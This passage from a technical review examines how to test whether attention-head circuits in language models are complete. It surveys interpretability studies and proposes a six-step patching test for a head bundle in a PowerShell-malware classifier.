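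Rai and colleagues also tried to find such groups without labels. They clustered the prompts by which connections mattered for each one, then searched for a circuit in each cluster. In the seven pairs with no transfer, the clusters largely separated the two variants. The circuits from these clusters worked on clearly different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random splits of the prompts produced a visible boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. The method could suggest groups of PowerShell scripts to test, but it would probably miss subtle differences.

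### Altered prompts for the indirect-object circuit

The 26-head circuit for the "Mary and John" task detects the repeated name and avoids predicting it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 small on prompts that should make this method fail because both names repeat. For example, it inserts "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". It also tests prompts where "Mary" occurs three times.

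| Prompt | Full model's margin | Original circuit's margin | Circuit ÷ model | Margin of a new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the procedure for running the circuit alone, which mean-ablates every path outside it, including those that carry information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. These heads then detect only "John" as repeated, so the circuit has an easier problem than the full model.

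They searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits added only 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. These additions brought the circuits' margins below the model's, to about 77 percent of it. The original circuit was wrong about the altered prompts, but the new search found no heads missing from it.

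The average margin also hid a difference between two groups of prompts. When "Mary" occurred twice, the full model's margin averaged 2.83 if the correct name came first in the sentence and 1.20 if it came second. One head, L2H2, attended more strongly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which of the repeated names the model suppresses.

### Circuits for individual prompts

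Name order also matters on the original prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. It starts from the heads that most directly affect the answer and identifies what made each one attend where it did. It splits the outputs of earlier components into "signals", each lying along one direction that the head can read. It then removes signals, strongest first, until the head's attention falls below a threshold, and repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced the removed signals.

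The prompts combined 15 wordings with both orders of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that matched the wordings.

Much of the variation in GPT-2 was in the signals rather than the heads. The name mover L9H9 took part in both clusters but received very different signals in each. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the correct name came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 had descriptions that passed a statistical check. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

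Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. The multilingual model mGPT reused components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some signals were specific to one language.

Variation of this kind wouldn't explain why patching failed to flip some verdicts in the PowerShell study. Patching a head replaces its whole output, regardless of which signals determined where it attended. A different mechanism could keep a verdict unchanged only if it used components outside the patched set.

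### Different circuits for the same computation

Two searches can also return different circuits when the model does the same thing on both sets of inputs. The main experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task, in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with D, and varied only how common the tokens were. The researchers ran the search program ACDC on four frequency bands and a control mix. They did three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

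The circuits differed a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. A researcher who ran only one search per band could easily have taken the 63 percent of connections not shared between bands as evidence of separate mechanisms.

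To test what the differences meant, the researchers took the connections found in every condition and added those specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band the added connections came from. In all but the smallest model, swapping internal states between prompts from different bands worked almost as well as swapping them within a band.

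The researchers checked that their methods could detect separate mechanisms where they exist. They trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of the trained models, ablation showed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search found differences in both structure and function.

These results mean that claims of separate mechanisms need stronger evidence, but they don't contradict the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying procedure unchanged, but adding a third person or asking about the eighth object may require extra steps. The PowerShell families are probably an intermediate case, since downloading a file and decoding a string are different operations that may lead to the same classification.

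Even in the copying task, circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer tokens had an accuracy of 92.1 percent on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands had an accuracy of 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-token circuits. Transfer can therefore be uneven even when the model doesn't use separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

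### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary from one input to the next, using six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10 percent of components as that example's circuit *Cᵢ*. The task's circuit *S* contained every component that appeared in at least half of the examples. They defined consistency as the average of

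|*S* ∩ *Cᵢ*| ÷ |*Cᵢ*|

which is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated *S* and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the average loss on that task from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The results for EAP-IG were:

| Units in the circuit | Median consistency | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
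| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Most examples of a task use largely the same heads and layers, which makes it less likely that different examples rely on entirely different circuits. But ablating the circuit of an unrelated task does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit, so the model could need many of these shared components for any task.

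In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head, L4H10, attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, while the other two attended to relevant words in every task. A circuit made only of heads would leave out the 14 MLP layers, so the 88.6 percent figure doesn't show how consistent such a circuit would be.

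The neuron results suggest more variation between inputs, but they are hard to interpret because examples with different words or numbers may use different neurons even if the model follows the same steps. The results also depend on the attribution method. With RelP, the consistency of heads and layers was 78.4 percent, and the RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had only 23 percent of their combined components in common.

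Fetterman didn't ablate the bundle of four PowerShell heads on other tasks, so the heads may specifically detect malicious scripts or may help the model answer any question with two possible labels. Li and Subramani show that an effect on the intended task isn't enough to tell which.

### Separating several mechanisms from one

A direct test would be to search for heads separately in two families, such as DownloadFile and DownloadString, and then patch each list of heads in both families. If the families use different components, each list should lower the margin in its own family more than the other list does. If they share a single mechanism, neither list should have a consistent advantage in its own family. Searches on random halves of one family would show how large an advantage can arise by chance.

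The comparison should use changes in margin rather than flip rates. If DownloadFile and DownloadString scripts with similar starting margins lose similar amounts of margin, the gap between their flip rates probably comes from differences in starting margin across the two groups. If one group loses much less, the model may be using other components for it. The partner scripts also need similar margins, because a barely benign partner's margin is closer to the original script's, which leaves less room for the patch to change it.

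To confirm a second mechanism, a researcher would have to find the components that the resistant scripts use. Patching those components should flip the resistant scripts but have little effect on scripts that already flip with the original heads. The -EncodedCommand family has seven pairs, too few for this test, but DownloadFile has 146. Fetterman also measured how much each of the four heads contributed along the malicious direction in each of 206 scripts, which provides some of the data for a first comparison between families.

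## How to test whether a circuit is complete

A model's classification can stay the same after the heads in a circuit are patched because of redundant paths, MLP layers, heads missing from the circuit, a second mechanism, or a large initial margin between the classes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to intervene on components outside the circuit as well as on the heads in it.

### A test sequence for the PowerShell heads

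The six steps below are a proposed test of whether the four-head bundle in Foundation-Sec is complete. Fetterman ran a version of step 2 but reports no results for the other steps.

All six steps use pairs that the model classifies correctly, and they patch only at the last token, where the model gives its verdict. The two scripts in a pair can differ in length, so most earlier tokens have no obvious counterpart in the partner. Patching the four heads this way should flip about as many verdicts as Fetterman found, 87 of 293. If it flips far fewer, the heads also affect the verdict at earlier tokens, and the steps need to patch those too. For each script, the researcher records the margin before and after patching and compares both with the partner's margin, which a complete patch would reach.

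1. Keep only the circuit. On the malicious script, hold the four heads at their original outputs and give the other 1,020 heads their outputs from the benign partner. Let the MLP layers recompute.
2. Remove only the circuit. Patch the four heads from the benign partner and leave everything else running. Then do the reverse, copying malicious outputs into the benign script.
3. Remove the same subsets from the circuit and the model. Patch each of the 16 subsets of the four heads in the full model and in the circuit from step 1, then compare the two margins. This takes 9,376 runs for 293 pairs.
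4. Add heads in rank order. Rank all heads by their effect on half of the pairs. On the other half, patch the top 8, then 16, 32 and so on, up to all 1,024. The last run should flip every pair, which also checks the code.
5. Patch the MLP layers alone, then together with the four heads.
6. Repeat the steps for each command family on held-out pairs, meaning pairs that played no part in choosing the heads.

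Some scripts occur in several pairs, so for steps 4 and 6 the researcher has to split the scripts, not just the pairs. Otherwise they could use the same script both to choose the heads and to test them.

The effect measured in step 1 includes whatever the MLP layers do with the heads' output. Repeating the step with the MLP layers also held at their benign outputs measures the four heads' direct contribution to the margin.

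The result also depends on which connections between heads the researcher keeps. Foundation-Sec's minimal route consists of L0H11 and three heads that it feeds. A researcher can keep just those three connections, or keep everything that L0H11 sends to later components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the second method raised the measured accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look faithful because of connections that aren't part of it.

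### What each explanation predicts

The table uses invented numbers for one malicious script that keeps its verdict in step 2. Its margin is +4 and its partner's is −4. In the rows for missing heads and MLP layers, for each script, the four heads contribute 1.5 points towards the correct class and unlisted components contribute the other 2.5.

| Explanation | Step 1: keep only the four heads | Step 2: patch only the four heads | Step 3: gap between model and circuit | Step 4: add heads in rank order | Step 5: patch the MLPs, then the four heads too |
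|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: another set of heads could do the same job | +4 | +4 | From 0 with no heads removed to 8 with all four | +4 until the set covers the other route | +4, then +4 |
| MLP layers write their own evidence | −1 | +1 | 5 for every subset | Gradual fall | −1, then −4 |
| Missing heads add to the margin | −1 | +1 | 5 for every subset | Gradual fall | +4, then +1 |
| Mixed inputs: this script uses other heads | −4 | +4 | 8 for every subset | +4 until the set covers those heads | +4, then +4 |
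| Threshold effect: this script started too far from zero | −1 | +1 | 5 for every subset | Gradual fall | As for MLP layers or missing heads |

Redundancy and mixed inputs would produce the same results in steps 2 and 5, and nearly the same in step 4. Step 1 distinguishes them because the four heads can maintain the classification on their own if the other route is a backup, but contribute nothing if the script relies on other heads. Step 6 is a second way to recognise mixed inputs, because heads chosen in one family should work best in that family if the inputs are mixed.

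Steps 1 to 4 give the same results whether the circuit is missing MLP layers or attention heads. In step 5, the researcher can distinguish the two by patching the MLP layers as well as the four heads and measuring how much further the margin falls. Patching only the MLP layers can mislead, because the margin also falls if those layers merely strengthen the four heads' signal. In that case, patching both lowers the margin no more than patching the heads alone.

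Even if the MLP layers write the remaining evidence, unlisted heads must supply them with information about the script. To test whether those heads also write evidence themselves, the researcher can patch them while holding the MLP layers at their original outputs. The margin of the invented script falls to −1 if they do and stays at +4 if they only supply the MLP layers.

A threshold effect explains why this script kept its verdict when others flipped, but another explanation is needed for which components supply the rest of its margin. Steps 1 to 5 don't distinguish the threshold effect from that other explanation. Evidence for a threshold effect would be other scripts that lost the same 3 points but flipped because they started closer to zero. Across whole families, it should appear in step 6 as similar drops in margin but different flip rates.

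More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, if the spare route ends in an MLP layer, patching the MLP layers along with the heads reverses the result, as in the second row, but step 1 still gives +4.

### Control experiments

Patching any four heads may move the margin, so each step needs a comparison with random heads from the same layers as the listed ones. Layer 12 has 28 other heads, which make 20,475 possible sets of four. The 87 verdicts flipped by Fetterman's bundle are much less impressive if typical sets flip 60 than if they flip five.

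Huang used this kind of control for the copying task in GPT-2 small, choosing the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and then measuring them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads from the whole model and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

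Huang's random sets took little compute because each reused effects already measured for single heads. This method can't detect redundancy or other joint effects, which appear only when several heads change at once. For the PowerShell bundle, the researcher would have to patch all the heads in each random set together, so 100 sets would take 29,300 runs on the 293 pairs.

A result should also hold on new data. In Huang's study, the ranking of heads was almost the same in both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. The evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on simple addition, and only 7.8 percent of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded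 it rose to 27.4 percent. The chosen heads did pass this comparison in a smaller model, DistilGPT2.

A control task for classifying PowerShell scripts could be another two-label question, such as whether a film review is positive. If patching the same four heads disrupts that answer just as much, the heads probably help with two-label questions in general. New PowerShell scripts should come from a different collection, because two halves of one collection may share the same quirks.

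The margin should be the main measure in every step because flips, like accuracy, have a floor and a ceiling. Once a pair has flipped, adding more heads can't flip it again, but its margin can keep falling.

To patch one head, the code also has to overwrite that head's values before they are mixed with those of other heads. Each head in an attention layer produces its own block of values. A matrix called the output projection then mixes the blocks, and the result is added to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head's block is 128 of the 4,096 values entering the projection. Overwriting 128 values of the projection's output instead changes part of what many heads contributed.

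Huang found this error in an existing program. In DistilGPT2, too, the effects measured by the wrong and corrected methods had a correlation of only 0.001. Automated checks can catch the error. Huang used them to confirm that the intervention changed only the intended head's block and that removing it restored the original output exactly.

### The closure test

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, built a pass-or-fail test from similar controls. Xu first grouped heads that tended to focus their attention on the same inputs, then set the outputs of one group to zero. The group passed this "closure test" if three things happened:

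- The loss rose while the accuracy and the logit of the correct token fell. (The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better.)
- At least one of these changes was well outside the range for five random sets of the same size.
- No more than one of the five random sets raised the loss as much.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random heads | Change in correct token's logit | Xu's verdict |
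|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 | Fail |

The rejected group of 22 heads came from OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many expert MLPs. Xu sorted 2,000 texts by the experts they used and searched for groups of heads within each kind of text. In one kind, with 637 texts, the groups matched known types of heads better than in any of ten random divisions of the data. The pattern was apparently real, but removing the 22 heads lowered the loss on those texts, and lowered it even more, by 1.25, on the other 1,363.

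Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise and are not a circuit. But on the 637 texts, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Both drops count as damage under Xu's criteria. Compared with the drops for random heads, the logit drop was larger and the accuracy drop was about the same. Xu's conclusion that the heads are not a circuit therefore depends, on those texts, on the loss.

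The loss can improve while the correct token's logit falls, because the loss depends on how that logit compares with all the others. If the competing logits fall further, the correct token becomes more likely. This is a reason to be careful with Xu's recommendation to treat the correct token's logit as the primary measure. The difference between two labels' logits avoids part of the problem, because any change common to both cancels out.

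The same point weakens Xu's explanation of Pythia's result on natural text. Removing the nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3 points but hardly changed the loss. Xu suggests that redundant later components partly rebuilt what the heads had supplied. But the loss would also have stayed the same if removing the heads had lowered every logit by 3 points, without any rebuilding. Recording the outputs of later components before and after the removal would show whether they compensated.

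Five random sets are also very few. Huang uses (*k* + 1) ÷ (*B* + 1) to calculate the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance, where *B* is the number of random sets and *k* is the number that match or beat the chosen heads. Even if none do, the probability is about 17 percent with five sets, compared with about 0.1 percent with 1,000.

Xu also applied the test to models at earlier stages of training, to see whether attention patterns are a good guide to what heads do. In Pythia, after about a billion training tokens, one group of heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to an average position, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo, after 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not do so yet, but removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. Fetterman's search began partly with heads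 that attend to suspicious commands, so it could have picked up heads that have no effect despite their attention pattern and missed heads that matter but don't show the pattern.

The closure test is useful for rejecting a list of heads, but passing it doesn't show that the list is complete. Half of a circuit could pass if removing that half does more damage than removing random heads. In the sequence for PowerShell, the closure test corresponds to step 2 with controls.

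### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the inputs. The test allows the circuit to win on between 40 and 60 percent.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the model's scores on individual inputs should be statistically unrelated to its original scores.
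- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and then remove connections from those paths.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in models compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. Two came from small transformers. The one for completing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for the "Mary and John" task and for the sentences about the end year of a war, failed all three tests.

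Shi and colleagues also applied a less demanding test, comparing the circuits with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the whole model. Both GPT-2 circuits were also larger than they needed to be, since removing about 20 percent of the connections in the "Mary and John" circuit, or about half of those in the other, caused little loss of faithfulness.

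For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. But for the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing activations throughout the whole model with values from matched prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit. Step 2 of the PowerShell sequence has the same weakness if a researcher runs it alone.

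Small samples also make the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because a circuit fails only if the data show a clear difference. With only the seven -EncodedCommand pairs, a circuit would fail an exact version of the equivalence test only if it won all seven or lost all seven. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

A pass can also be misleading when there is plenty of data. The equivalence test counts wins but ignores their size, so a circuit that is 5 points too high on half of the scripts and 5 points too low on the rest would pass. The independence test checks for a relationship between two sets of scores. If removing the four PowerShell heads left every malicious script with a margin of exactly +3, those margins would be unrelated to the original ones, and the circuit would pass even though the model still classified every script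 correctly. Reporting the margins themselves would reveal both problems.

### Proofs for small models

All of these tests sample inputs, so a circuit could still fail on an input that nobody tried. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a verification program to bound the largest possible difference between the two outputs.

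A circuit can be proven robust in two ways. For input robustness, the components outside the circuit have fixed values, and the proof covers every input within a small distance of given examples, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a test image. For patching robustness, the input stays fixed, and the proof covers every combination of values that the other components could take on any input within that distance.

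Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The circuits consisted of individual neurons in the digit classifier and image filters in the others, and most contained fewer than 70 components. Circuits found by sampling inputs in the usual way were robust throughout the input region in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were robust in every case, as certification guarantees, and were only slightly larger. For photographs, for example, the average rose from 16.5 to 19.2 filters. Certification took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

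Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of minimality. A circuit can be minimal in the sense that removing any one component breaks it, and still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one component computes the answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two leaves the other unopposed and makes the circuit wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. Real models also contain components that work against each other, such as the name movers and negative name movers in the "Mary and John" circuit. A minimality test that removes one head at a time could therefore keep an opposing pair that the behaviour doesn't need.

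A certified circuit isn't necessarily complete. If two routes can each produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them could receive both certificates. Hadad and colleagues' search for "blocking sets" is more useful for finding such routes. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If either of two routes is enough, neither is a blocking set by itself, but the two together are. A blocking set whose members don't block individually is therefore a sign of redundancy. In their experiments, they searched sets of up to three components.

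We can't get these guarantees for the PowerShell models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks. Small continuous changes also don't represent edits to text well. An attacker who replaces Invoke-WebRequest with its short form, "iwr", changes whole tokens, and the new script could be far outside the region around the original that a proof would cover.

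### Testing the tests on known models

Researchers can try a method on a model whose workings they already know before trusting it on a model like Llama. Such models include the compiled models that Shi and colleagues used, InterpBench's collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits, and the small two-rule transformers in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Benchmarks can also compare search methods without a known answer for every task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of the gradient method EAP-IG had the best average performance on one such benchmark, MIB. This ranking can help a researcher choose a search method, but it doesn't show that the circuit the method finds for a new task is complete.

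*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model built to be easier to interpret and trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass anything on for a given token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Another language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time for this model's neurons and 61 percent of the time for those of an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

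On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction. When they set all other neurons to zero, "eat" kept 95 percent of its original probability. When they set only those 11 to zero, "eat" still kept about 20 percent. Even in this model, a circuit with a high faithfulness score does not explain all of the prediction.

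The 95 percent figure would also be lower if it were measured in log-odds. The fall in probability from 0.98 to about 0.93 reduces the log-odds by about a third, from 3.9 to 2.6. The circuit explains the choice of "eat" well, but not all of the model's confidence in it. On 15 other prompts, 14 circuits reached the same faithfulness with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

Korznikov and colleagues know which eight neurons are active at each layer of the sparse model and what each adds to the residual stream, but they still had to search for the neurons responsible for "eat". There is no known correct circuit to compare with the 11 neurons they found. Their circuit also includes no attention heads, which remain active in both tests.

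Results from a sparse model may not carry over to ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined the functions of roughly 150 sparse neurons. A method that identifies the right neurons in the sparse model could therefore fail in a dense one, where removing a neuron disturbs many functions at once. The circuits in compiled models are known exactly, but these models perform only the simple task written into them.

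The six-step PowerShell sequence also needs to be tested on models whose mechanisms are known. A researcher could train small classifiers that each fit one row of the table of predictions, such as one with two interchangeable routes and one that uses different heads for different inputs. Before applying the six steps, the researcher would have to confirm by direct ablation that each classifier works as intended. If the steps failed to identify the right row in models this simple, their results on Foundation-Sec would be hard to trust. Success would show that the steps can separate the explanations when only one applies, but they might still fail in an eight-billion-parameter model where several may apply to the same script.
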